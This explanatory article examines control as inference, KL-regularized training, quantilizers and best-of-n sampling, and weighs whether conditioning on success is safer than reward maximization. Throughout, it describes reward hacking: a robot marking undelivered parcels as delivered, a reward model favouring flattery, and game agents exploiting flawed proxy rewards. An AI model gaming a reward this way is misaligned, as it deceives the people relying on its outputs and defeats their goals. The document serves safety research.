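# Safety implications of treating control and planning as probabilistic inference

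## Two ways to give an agent a goal

Control as inference, also called planning as inference, is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for choosing actions by computing a conditional probability. In the more familiar approach, reinforcement learning (RL), a system receives a numerical score for what it does, called the reward, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most of it. Control as inference instead takes a probability model of how things usually go, assumes that they went well, and works out which actions probably came before. For example, it might assume that a robot reached the far side of a room and compute what the robot was most likely doing on the way.

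The same pattern appears outside robotics. A return-conditioned model learns to predict actions from records of past runs and their scores. Its operators then give it a high score and carry out the actions it predicts. Developers shift language models toward high-scoring answers while keeping their output close to what they would have produced otherwise. A prompt can also work this way. Someone who types "the following proof is correct" above a blank page conditions a text predictor on success and has it write the proof.

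People disagree about whether a system built this way is safer than one that simply maximizes a reward, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a little mathematics.

### The decision problem

At each time step, a robot delivering parcels in an office building is in some state (its position and remaining charge) and takes an action (roll forward, turn or wait). The next state depends on the current state and the action, and sometimes on chance, because a wheel may slip or a door may be shut. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is a number attached to each step, say -1 for every minute spent, and the return is the total reward over one run. Textbooks call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

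A policy can earn different returns on different runs because of chance. The standard aim is therefore to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. A route that usually takes 1 minute but takes 11 minutes one time in ten has an expected return of -2, so it is better than a route that always takes 3 minutes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes this aim as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, the usual standard of rational choice in economics and decision theory. Many definitions also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 so that earlier rewards count for more. Discounting changes nothing important here, since it is equivalent to adding a small chance at every step that the run ends.

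RL researchers distinguish prediction from control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines prediction as estimating the expected return of a fixed policy, and control as finding the policy that maximizes that return. Control as inference uses the tools of prediction to do something like control.

### Bayes' rule and KL divergence

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability on learning that some event happened:

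p(A given B) = p(B given A) × p(A) / p(B)

Here p(A) is the prior, the probability of A before learning B, and p(A given B) is the posterior, the probability of A after learning B. Conditioning on B means assuming B is true and updating every other probability by this rule.

Suppose a courier takes the motorway on 70% of days and the back road on 30%. She arrives on time half the time by the motorway and 90% of the time by the back road. The probability that she takes the motorway and arrives on time is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and for the back road it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Given that she arrived on time today, the posterior is 56% motorway and 44% back road, which is each number divided by their sum.

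The back road gives the courier a better chance of being on time, so a maximizer would take it every day. The motorway still has the higher posterior probability because she takes it so often. If she now picked her route at random from the posterior, she would be on time more often than before, but less often than if she always took the back road.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution q and an old one p, it is the average, under q, of the natural logarithm of q/p, measured in nats. Moving the courier from 70/30 to 56/44 gives a divergence of about 0.04 nats, and moving her onto the back road every day gives 1.2. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite when the new one gives any probability to an outcome that had zero probability under the old one. The divergence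 of q from p generally differs from the divergence of p from q.

### Treating success as evidence

The courier's punctuality is a real event that someone could check, but a reward is a number, and we have to turn it into events before we can apply Bayes' rule. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the standard way to do this.

The starting point is a probability model that contains no goal, so the runs it generates are aimless. It has a starting state, the dynamics, and a prior over actions, which Levine takes to be uniform (every action equally likely).

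Now add to each time step an invented yes-or-no event, "this step was optimal". This is the optimality variable. Nobody ever observes it, and it corresponds to nothing in the building. Its probability is, by stipulation,

p(step is optimal, given state and action) = exp(reward)

where exp is the exponential function. A reward of 0 makes the step certainly optimal, a reward of -1 gives 37%, and a reward of -5 gives less than 1%. A positive reward would give a probability above 1, which is nonsense, but the repair is easy: subtract the largest possible reward from all of them. Or one can stop calling the thing a probability. Murphy describes it as really just a non-negative weight that biases the choice of runs, and the algebra comes out the same.

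Then condition on every step having been optimal. Probabilities of separate events multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds up what is inside them, so the rewards along a run collect into the return:

p(run, given that every step was optimal) ∝ p(run) × exp(return)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The reward appears in an exponential because an exponential converts a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities, which is the form that inference algorithms need.

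The policy is the probability of each action in each state, given that all steps from there on are optimal. Levine computes it backward from the end of the run. At the last step, an action's chance of being optimal is exp(reward). One step earlier, the chance that the action and everything after it are optimal is exp(reward) times the average chance of staying optimal from wherever the action leads, and so on back to the start. When outcomes are random, lucky outcomes have more influence on this average. The policy then gives each action a probability proportional to its prior times its chance of an all-optimal future. The logarithms of these chances behave much like the value functions of ordinary RL, which give the expected future reward from each state. The difference is that a "soft" maximum over actions, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the hard one.

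### A case without chance

Suppose the robot has two plans for crossing the building, both certain to work. One takes a minute and has a return of -1, and the other takes two minutes and has a return of -2. Before conditioning, the plans are equally likely.

The weights are exp(-1) = 0.368 and exp(-2) = 0.135. Dividing each by their sum gives 73% for the quick plan and 27% for the slow one. So the robot, told to act as though everything had gone optimally, still takes the slow plan about one time in four, even when it follows the posterior exactly.

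What determines how often it does so is the temperature, the number by which one divides the reward before taking the exponential. At temperature 0.1 the returns become -10 and -20, and the quick plan gets 99.995%. At temperature 10 they become -0.1 and -0.2, and the robot is close to tossing a coin. The prior matters as well. Here is the probability of the quick plan when the two plans start out even, and when the quick plan starts out as a rarity:

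| Temperature | Prior of 50% | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

A plan that was rare under the prior stays rare at temperature 1, even though it is the better one, but at temperature 0.1 the prior hardly matters.

Adding the same constant to both returns would not change the figures in the table, but doubling the returns would, because it has the same effect as halving the temperature. Doubling the reward doesn't change what a pure maximizer does. Under control as inference, though, the size of the reward is part of how the goal is specified, and Levine notes that one could drop the temperature and scale the reward instead.

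So what does the 73/27 policy maximize, if not the return? The answer involves entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is: zero for a policy that always does the same thing, and highest for one that picks evenly. When there is no chance in the environment and the prior is uniform, Levine shows that conditioning on optimality gives exactly the policy with the highest

expected return + temperature × entropy

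Let Z be the sum of exp(return) over all the plans, and keep the temperature at 1. The KL divergence of any policy from the posterior equals ln Z minus the total of the policy's expected return and entropy. A KL divergence is never negative, so this total can never exceed ln Z, and it reaches ln Z only when the policy is the posterior. In the two-plan case, ln Z is -0.687. Always taking the quick plan gives a total of -1 + 0 = -1, an even split gives -1.5 + 0.693 = -0.807, and the 73/27 split, which is the posterior, gives -1.269 + 0.582 = -0.687.

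As the temperature approaches zero, the entropy bonus vanishes and the objective becomes ordinary reward maximization. With a non-uniform prior, the bonus becomes a penalty for KL divergence from the prior, and the objective becomes KL-regularized RL.

Levine describes a four-legged robot rewarded for speed in any direction. Under standard RL, it learns to run in one arbitrary direction. With the entropy bonus, the best policy is to run in all directions with equal probability, since no direction earns more than another and the bonus rewards spreading probability across them.

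### Soft and hard conditioning

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 runs under its prior, 500 by each plan. After each run, we toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability exp(return), and we discard the run if it lands tails. About 184 quick runs and 68 slow ones remain, which is again 73% and 27%. This is soft conditioning, in which every run has some chance of being kept and runs with higher returns have a greater chance.

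Hard conditioning replaces the coin with a definite test, such as reaching a goal or scoring at least some return, and keeps only the runs that pass. In the two-plan case, a test of "return of at least -1" keeps only the quick plan, however rare it was. A test of "at least -2" keeps both plans and leaves the prior unchanged. A test of "at least 0" keeps neither, so Bayes' rule gives an undefined result. Hard conditioning does not favor runs that pass by a larger margin.

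The clearest early example is *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003), which treats actions as hidden variables with their own prior probabilities and computes their posterior, conditioned on reaching a goal state within a set number of steps. *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (Toussaint and Storkey, 2006) points out that this method has to fix the length of the run in advance, for no principled reason, and that the most probable action sequence need not maximize expected return.

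### Where the idea came from

Levine traces the link between control and inference back to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's past states could also solve certain control problems. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) gave conditions under which a learning rule Hinton had proposed in 1989 is sure to raise the average return. They did this by mapping the rule onto expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. In 2003 Attias treated planning as inferring a posterior over actions. In 2006 Toussaint and Storkey found a version that matches expected return exactly. The same year, Emanuel Todorov described a class of control problems that become linear, and so much easier to solve, after an exponential transformation. In 2010 Brian Ziebart used an equivalent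 model without optimality variables, mainly to infer people's rewards from their behavior. Levine put these pieces into common notation in a 2018 tutorial, which gave the optimality variable its familiar form. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the optimality variables again and treats the policy itself as the unknown quantity, so that policies with a higher expected return are more probable.

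These authors computed different things. Toussaint and Storkey rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each as the probability of a success event, with no exponential. They then look for the policy that makes success most likely, rather than inferring which actions probably preceded a success. Repeating the inference connects the two problems. In the courier example, conditioning once on her punctuality raises the probability of the back road from 30% to 44%. Using 44% as the new prior and conditioning again raises it to 58%. With more repetitions it approaches 100%, the probability a maximizer would give the back road from the start. Toussaint and Storkey's algorithm repeats inference in a similar way, but uses a greedier update that converges faster. They show that with exact inference it is effectively the same as policy iteration, a classical method for maximizing expected return.

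*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers use "planning as inference" inconsistently. Some look for the single most probable run, some sum over all runs, and others look for the best fixed list of actions while averaging over random outcomes. The paper shows that planning proper matches none of these when outcomes are uncertain, and that the usual substitutes are adequate only when the environment has little randomness. It is therefore probably worth checking which type of inference a safety claim refers to.

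### When the stated goal is the wrong one

Most of the safety argument concerns specification errors, which are mismatches between the goal someone wrote down and the goal they had in mind. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Murphy also repeats Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a system rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because nobody wrote down the constraints. Researchers call this reward hacking. The reward actually used is the proxy reward, and what people want is the true utility.

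Conditioning is also subject to such errors. Suppose the delivery robot's operators condition on the event "the system lists the parcel as delivered". This event includes runs in which the parcel reaches the right desk, but also runs in which the robot marks the parcel as delivered and leaves it in the elevator. How often the conditioned robot falsely marks a parcel as delivered depends partly on how common that behavior was under the prior, and opinions differ on this point.

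One view is that conditioning is safer than maximizing because the result stays tied to a prior of ordinary behavior. Another is that conditioning is maximizing in another form and has the same dangers. A third view is that the setup itself is based on a misreading of reward, because it treats an expression of what somebody wants as a likelihood, which is how probable some evidence is.

Some of the questions between the two approaches are mathematical, such as whether exact inference assumes good luck and how much harm that does. Another is whether a prior limits the damage when the reward is wrong, and whether it still does so when the proxy reward has extreme values. Other questions depend on how trained systems behave. These include what return-conditioned models do when a high return in their data came from luck, whether a conditioned predictor accounts for its own future actions, and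 whether anyone can trust a prior learned from data. It also matters what a predictor infers about the world when its operators condition it on something very improbable, and whether labeling good and bad behavior in a language model's training text makes the good behavior easier to elicit.

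## The case that conditioning is safer than maximizing

People who think conditioning is safer often start with a problem in training a language model on reward alone. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. If the only aim is the highest expected reward, the best model puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, because any probability on the second-best text lowers the average. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse.

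Collapse happens even when the reward is perfect, though a wrong reward makes the problem worse. If the reward captured human taste exactly, the optimal model would give everyone who asked for a short story the same one, the best there is. Korbak and colleagues concede that for some tasks, such as translation, a user may want only the best answer. They would keep the whole distribution even there, because the spread of a large model's answers indicates its uncertainty fairly well, and the single most probable output is often poor.

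Real training runs usually show the milder symptoms. Researchers have seen fine-tuned models become repetitive and less fluent in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

Collapse shows that maximizing discards the prior, though dull output is not itself a catastrophe. A text that the original model would have produced once in a trillion tries beats every ordinary text if it scores even slightly higher, and texts that exploit flaws in the reward are quite likely to be strange.

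### Charging for distance from the prior

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. This gives the KL-regularized objective:

expected reward - temperature × KL(policy from prior)

The policy that maximizes it takes only a few lines to find. Write π(x) for the policy's probability of text x, π₀(x) for the prior's, r(x) for the reward and T for the temperature. Spelling out the KL divergence turns the objective into a single sum over texts:

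Σ π(x) × [r(x) - T ln(π(x) / π₀(x))]

Since r(x) equals T ln exp(r(x)/T), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

-T Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / [π₀(x) exp(r(x)/T)] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression in square brackets does not add up to 1 over all texts. Call its total Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/T) / Z

The objective is now T ln Z - T × KL(π from π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which is the prior times exp(reward/temperature), normalized. This is the posterior from conditioning on optimality, with the original language model in place of Levine's uniform prior.

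Suppose a model has only three possible replies to a customer whose parcel is late, and the reward model mistakenly gives its top score to gushing flattery.

| Reply | Reward | Prior | Posterior, T = 10 | Posterior, T = 1 | Posterior, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland apology | 1 | 60% | 57.5% | 34.6% | under 0.1% |
| New delivery date | 2 | 39% | 41.3% | 61.1% | 0.2% |
| Flattery | 3 | 1% | 1.2% | 4.3% | 99.8% |

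A pure maximizer would send flattery every time. At temperature 1, the most common reply is the useful one, because flattery is rare under the prior and its two extra points of reward don't make up for that. The posterior also scores highest on the objective, which is reward minus divergence from the prior. It scores 1.70 - 0.15 = 1.55, compared with 1.41 for the unchanged prior and 3 - 4.61 = -1.61 for constant flattery. At temperature 0.1, however, the rarity of flattery under the prior no longer protects against it.

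Computing the posterior directly is infeasible because Z is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 fragments. Statisticians handle such cases with variational inference, in which they search a family of distributions they can work with for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Training a neural network on the KL-regularized objective does exactly this. The family is everything the network can represent, and training never needs the value of Z because Z is the same for all policies.

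If we subtract 3 from every reward in the table, the top score becomes 0 and Z becomes the probability that a reply drawn from the prior is optimal, which here is 23%. At temperature 1, training therefore raises a lower bound on ln Z, the log-probability of the evidence.

One can still describe this as reinforcement learning by including the penalty in the reward and saying that the model maximizes the sum. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, objects that this adjusted reward depends on the policy itself, whereas a standard reward does not. The more often the policy produces a text, the lower its adjusted reward, which prevents collapse.

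Korbak and colleagues also cite empirical results. Reward maximization without the KL term leads to degenerate text, while generative distributional control, which minimizes a divergence from a target distribution and isn't equivalent to RL, gets results comparable to KL-regularized RL. They conclude that the divergence, rather than the maximizing, accounts for the success of KL-regularized RL. This is decent evidence about fluency and variety, but the comparisons did not measure harm.

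### Stating the target and reaching it

The Bayesian picture is attractive in practice because it splits the work into two steps. Developers first specify the behavior they want as a target distribution, then choose an algorithm to approximate it. Either step can go wrong on its own. In the parcel example, giving flattery 3 points is an error in the target, and a better algorithm would only reproduce that error more faithfully. If the target were fine but training stopped too early, or the network could not represent the posterior, the error would be in the approximation.

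The target also need not come from a numerical reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Let b(x) be 0 if text x contains a curse and 1 if it doesn't. The target is then

π*(x) = π₀(x) b(x) / Z

(The paper swaps the two values of b, which would specify a system that produces only texts with curses.) If 2% of the prior's texts contain a curse, Z is 0.98. Each clean text becomes about 2% more likely, cursing texts get probability zero, and the divergence from the prior is only 0.02 nats. The distribution doesn't collapse, because the filter gives every clean text the same weight.

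Because this is hard conditioning, we can sample from the target exactly, without training, by discarding every draw that contains a curse. This suggests a way to distinguish the two kinds of failure, at least when curse-free texts are common enough to collect. If the filtered samples are bad, the target is wrong. If they are good but the fine-tuned model is bad, the problem is the approximation.

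### Quantilizers

The curse filter barely changes the prior because nearly everything passes. A filter that lets through only excellent results changes it more. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how much more for a design she called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the design with the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. A maximizer may crash the market in the process, since nothing in its goal penalizes that.

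A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions that its operators trust, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and samples from these in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have some probability under that distribution. Quantilizing is hard conditioning on the event "this action is in the top q".

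Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out the proof that this limits harm. Write D(a) for the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. An action outside the top fraction has Q(a) = 0. An action inside it keeps its old probability divided by q, so that the total comes to 1, and an action on the boundary gets whatever share is left over. So for every action,

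Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does beyond what the utility function records, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ D(a) h(a) / q

and the last sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, divided by q. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

Suppose people choose among a million equally likely plans, one of which is disastrous. Their risk of choosing it is one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the 10,000 highest-ranked plans and draws one at random. In the worst case, the disastrous plan is among them, and the chance of drawing it is one in 10,000. If a flaw in the utility function ranks that plan first, a maximizer is certain to choose it. If harm is unrelated to the ranking, the quantilizer's risk stays at one in a million.

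Taylor also showed that quantilizing gets the most utility of any policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. It does so by raising the best-ranked actions to that limit and dropping the rest. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) considers an agent that instead maximizes a weighted sum of utility and typicality. This does not give the same protection, because the agent still settles on one fixed action, whose hidden harm may be unlimited. KL-regularized RL avoids this particular problem because its penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities and so favors spreading probability across actions.

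Satisficing is a simpler proposal in which an agent accepts any action that is good enough, which may include building a maximizer to do the task. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such delegation is very rare in its trusted distribution.

The bound weakens when a system quantilizes repeatedly, and Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes afresh at each of three steps with q = 0.01, a sequence of three actions can become 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the bound no longer protects against a one-in-a-million disaster. Ranking whole plans and drawing once avoids this.

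The assumption that hidden harm is never negative also matters. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, the trusted distribution may look harmless on average because rare benefits cancel rare disasters, and a quantilizer might keep the disasters and drop the benefits. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If losses are limited but gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximizing, not from quantilizing. Carey's post treats the hidden effects of fully general, autonomous tasks as unlimited, since their consequences can spread a long way. That leaves quantilizing for narrower tasks, where a modest improvement on human performance is enough.

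Carey also tested the idea in three simulated games, using several thousand recorded human attempts and a deliberately flawed proxy reward in each. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the agent trained purely on reward leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the reward-trained agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. Quantilizers, built by imitating only the best-scoring human attempts, did better at the intended task than the reward-trained agents in all three games.

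Compared with plain imitation of all the attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a car-driving task and in pinball, the only one of the three games where the theoretical guarantee applied. So these experiments support the claim that staying near human behavior beats maximizing a bad proxy, but they give much weaker support to the claim that quantilizing improves on copying people.

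### If the reward can be fooled

The reward in these methods is usually itself a trained model, and Korbak and colleagues admit that it stays exploitable even when the procedure is treated as Bayesian inference. A reward model learns from people's judgments of which of two texts is better, but in two studies Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Reward models also have adversarial examples, inputs that get high scores for no good reason, and a language model optimized against the reward can learn to produce them.

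The prior can keep exploits rare. Suppose ordinary texts score about 0, and a nonsense text that the reward model overrates has a prior probability of one in a billion. At temperature 1, a score of 5 multiplies the nonsense text's odds by about 150, which still leaves it at roughly one in seven million. A score of 20.7 makes it as likely as all the ordinary texts together, because exp(20.7) is about a billion. At a score of 25, it makes up nearly 99% of the output. The prior thus protects against a reward error up to about T × ln(1/prior probability), where T is the temperature, so halving the temperature halves this limit.

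A quantilizer, by contrast, uses only the ranking of scores. With q = 0.01, the same text's probability can rise to at most one in ten million, whether its score is 5 or 5,000. This seems to be an advantage of hard conditioning over exponential conditioning when extreme scores are possible, especially if the reward errors are heavy-tailed. But the protection depends on exploits being rare. If 1% of the trusted distribution's actions exploit errors in the utility function and outrank all the others, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses only those actions.

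### If restraint costs too much

The other main objection is about performance. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider quantilizers and satisficers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They accept the intuition behind these designs, that cheating a reward takes more optimization than finding the intended behavior. But they expect a significant loss of performance, because the designs restrict all of an agent's planning and not only the harmful part, and they do not expect the safety benefit to justify that loss.

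This is a forecast rather than a measurement. Shah and colleagues note that most methods of this type had not been tried in frontier systems. Developers also already accept some restraint, since fine-tuning from human feedback commonly includes a KL penalty, and the resulting models work well. That is only a partial answer, because a penalty strong enough to keep text fluent need not be strong enough to keep an agent safe. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing such settings.

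*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes the natural way to build a quantilizer: draw many outputs from a generative model and return the best one. Reaching the top fraction q of outputs takes about 1/q draws, so the top 1% takes around 100 and the top millionth around a million, while the strength of selection grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. Jermyn suspects that training a larger model for longer would be a better use of money. One reader replied that developers could train a second model on the filtered outputs, which would avoid repeating the draws each time.

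Jermyn's deeper objection is that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the same extent that it becomes more capable, and this is harder to answer. Suppose a task is so hard that only one human attempt in a million would succeed. To succeed reliably, a quantilizer needs q of about one in a million, and at that setting the bound allows a one-in-a-million disaster to become a certainty. The disaster may still be unlikely if disasters are no more common among successful attempts than among others, but the bound no longer guarantees this. The same reader answered that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from, and only where the training distribution is safe and the filter need not be severe. That seems the right way to defend the proposal, though it means quantilizers can't safely be relied on for the hardest tasks.

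### What the view needs to be true

Both the soft and the hard versions obey one inequality, which follows from Bayes' rule:

p(harm given success) ≤ p(harm) / p(success)

p(success) is q for a quantilizer, and for the exponential version it is the prior probability of being optimal when the largest reward is set to zero. In the parcel example, that prior probability was 23%, and the probability of flattery rose from 1% to 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%.

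The safety argument requires a prior that makes disasters very unlikely. A reward function can safely omit penalties for some disasters, as long as the prior almost never produces them. If the prior is a model trained to imitate people, its rare outputs must be as harmless as those of the people it imitates.

The denominator has to be large, so the condition must be one that samples from the prior already meet fairly often, such as being a good answer to an ordinary question. An improbable condition loosens the bound, and when the condition is a prompt, it may also change what a predictor infers about who is writing.

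Reward errors must also be tolerable, and under the exponential version they directly affect the denominator. At temperature 1, a single nonsense text that scores 25 points above everything else becomes the new standard of optimality. Ordinary good texts then count as failures, and p(success) falls from nearly 1 to about one in a billion.

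## The case that conditioning is maximizing in another form

The posterior that makes conditioning look safe is also the unique maximizer of the KL-regularized objective. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof.

A system that conditions perfectly therefore produces the same outputs, with the same probabilities, as one that perfectly maximizes reward minus a penalty for diverging from the prior. Anyone who fears the second has equal reason to fear the first. On this view, any safety comes from the prior, the reward and the temperature, and calling the procedure "inference" adds none by itself.

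### Lowering the temperature

For two texts x and y, the posterior odds are

π*(x) / π*(y) = [π₀(x) / π₀(y)] × exp((r(x) - r(y)) / T)

The prior odds stay fixed as the temperature falls, while the exponential grows without limit. For example, a harmful plan might have a prior probability of one in a billion and score one point more than every ordinary plan. At temperature 1, its probability is under three in a billion, and at 0.1 it is about 22 in a million. At 0.048 it is as likely as all the ordinary plans together, and at 0.03 it is about 300,000 times as likely. So a modest change in temperature can take the system from almost never choosing the plan to almost always choosing it.

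Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) that, in the limit, the optimal policy simply maximizes reward over whatever has some probability under the prior. That restriction rules out little for a language model, which normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. Otherwise, the prior only breaks ties in the limit. If the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it, all passing texts tie, and the limit is the prior restricted to those texts, which is exactly hard conditioning on passing.

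Developers can also lower the temperature without intending to. Training often runs in rounds, with each round's model serving as the prior for the next. If every round conditions perfectly at temperature T, then after m rounds the result is the original prior times exp(m × reward / T), the same as a single round at temperature T/m.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained a small open-weight language model, Qwen3.5-9B, for eight such rounds. They set the temperature to 0.375, so the nominal temperature relative to the original model fell to 0.047. In one task the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, and in the other it moved among twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. Because training stopped short of the optimum in each round, the temperatures that fitted the results were a little over three times the nominal ones. With the fitted temperatures,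 the exponential formula predicted the changes in the model's choice probabilities fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89. This is good evidence that the formula describes real training when there are few enough options to count, but weaker evidence about open-ended text.

### Moving the prior into the reward

The prior looks like a separate safeguard, but at a fixed temperature it is interchangeable with part of the reward. Levine remarks that a uniform prior loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior. To do this, add T ln π₀(x) to the reward of each text and make the prior uniform. The posterior is then proportional to

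exp((r(x) + T ln π₀(x)) / T) = π₀(x) exp(r(x) / T)

which is what it was before. Here is the calculation for the three replies about a late parcel, at temperature 1:

| Reply | Reward | Log of prior | Adjusted reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland apology | 1 | -0.51 | 0.49 | 34.6% |
| New delivery date | 2 | -0.94 | 1.06 | 61.1% |
| Flattery | 3 | -4.61 | -1.61 | 4.3% |

The last column matches the posterior from the original prior and reward. An engineer can therefore make flattery rare under the prior or deduct 4.61 points for it and build the same system.

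The transfer also works in reverse. We can relabel the posterior as the prior and set every reward to zero. The system then only samples from its prior, though that prior may be the product of intense optimization.

Wang and colleagues study a partial transfer, which keeps the prior in place and also adds a multiple of its logarithm to the reward. At temperature 1, adding the log-prior once amounts to squaring every prior probability and renormalizing. Subtracting it once cancels the prior, and subtracting it more than once favors outputs that the prior makes unlikely.

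However, moving the prior into the rewards preserves the system's behavior only at the temperature where it is done. Suppose someone keeps the adjusted rewards from the table, with their uniform prior, and lowers the temperature to 0.1. The new delivery date gets 99.7% of the probability, while in the original version at the same temperature, flattery gets 99.8%. The two versions are identical at temperature 1, but as the temperature falls, the log-prior's weight relative to the original reward stays fixed in the adjusted version and shrinks in the original. A designer who plans to change the temperature later needs to know which version is running.

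### Selecting the best of many samples

Hard conditioning also solves a maximization problem. It selects the outputs that pass a test by restricting the prior to them. Of all policies certain to pass, the restricted prior has the smallest KL divergence from the original prior. That divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the prior chance of passing. Keeping the top 10% of outputs gives a divergence of 2.30 nats, and keeping the top 0.1% gives 6.91.

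A common approximation is best-of-n sampling, which keeps the best of n draws from the prior, as in Jermyn's quantilizer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw from the prior scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same reward, the probability of returning y is

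F(y)ⁿ - F⁻(y)ⁿ

because all n draws must score no higher than y, and they must not all score lower. For flattery, which has the top score and a prior of 1%, this is 1 - 0.99ⁿ. That gives 9.6% for n = 10, 63% for n = 100 and 99.996% for n = 1,000. The formula also implies that no output can become more than n times as likely as under the prior, the same cap that a quantilizer has with q = 1/n.

Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the prior as

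ln n - (n - 1)/n

which is 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, the worst that can happen is that the model always returns the better output, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The parcel example also falls below the bound, with a true divergence of 0.94 nats at n = 10.

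The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. If no output has a prior probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n - 1)δ. Keeping this bound under 0.1 nats requires δ below about 1 in 1,800 for n = 10, and below about 1 in 20 million for n = 1,000. Essays easily meet the second condition, but yes-or-no answers don't meet either.

How closely best-of-n matches exponential conditioning depends on which reward is meant. Wang and colleagues report that, for the original reward, earlier work found that the two match in the limit under simplifying assumptions, but not in general for finite n. A softer variant, which picks among the n draws with probability proportional to exp(reward/T), approaches the exponential posterior with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

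Best-of-n matches exponential conditioning exactly if the reward is changed to ln F(y), where F(y) is the probability that a sample from the prior scores below y. When ties are impossible and individual outputs are very improbable, best-of-n multiplies the prior probability of y by n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exponential conditioning with this reward at a temperature of 1/(n - 1). The temperature is 0.11 for best-of-10 and 0.001 for best-of-1,000. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the related, more general point that when developers intend to use a model with best-of-n or another sampling procedure, the best policy to train is the solution of KL-regularized RL with a suitably transformed reward.

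But being equivalent to a maximizer doesn't reduce the compute that sampling needs. Reaching a divergence of 20 nats would take more than a billion draws per answer, while a policy trained by RL could produce such an answer in one draw.

### Do the arguments against maximizers carry over?

The best-known argument against maximizers is the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of many options tends to pick one whose score is overestimated, and the overestimate grows with the number of options. Alignment researchers debated in an online forum whether this also applies to conditioning.

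One participant saw conditioning and maximizing as different procedures that produce different kinds of output. In this view, people seem to plan by imagining plausible plans and favoring those that look likely to work. If they instead searched all possible plans for the one with the highest score, they would find gibberish that the scorer wrongly rates highly, or a coherent but mad plan. Another participant replied that, by the KL derivation, conditioning is maximizing with a penalty for departing from ordinary behavior, so the standard arguments about maximizing should apply to it too.

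The first participant accepted the algebra but not the conclusion. Conditioning maximizes over distributions, but a running system draws individual samples, and the derivation doesn't show that drawing one maximizes anything over samples.

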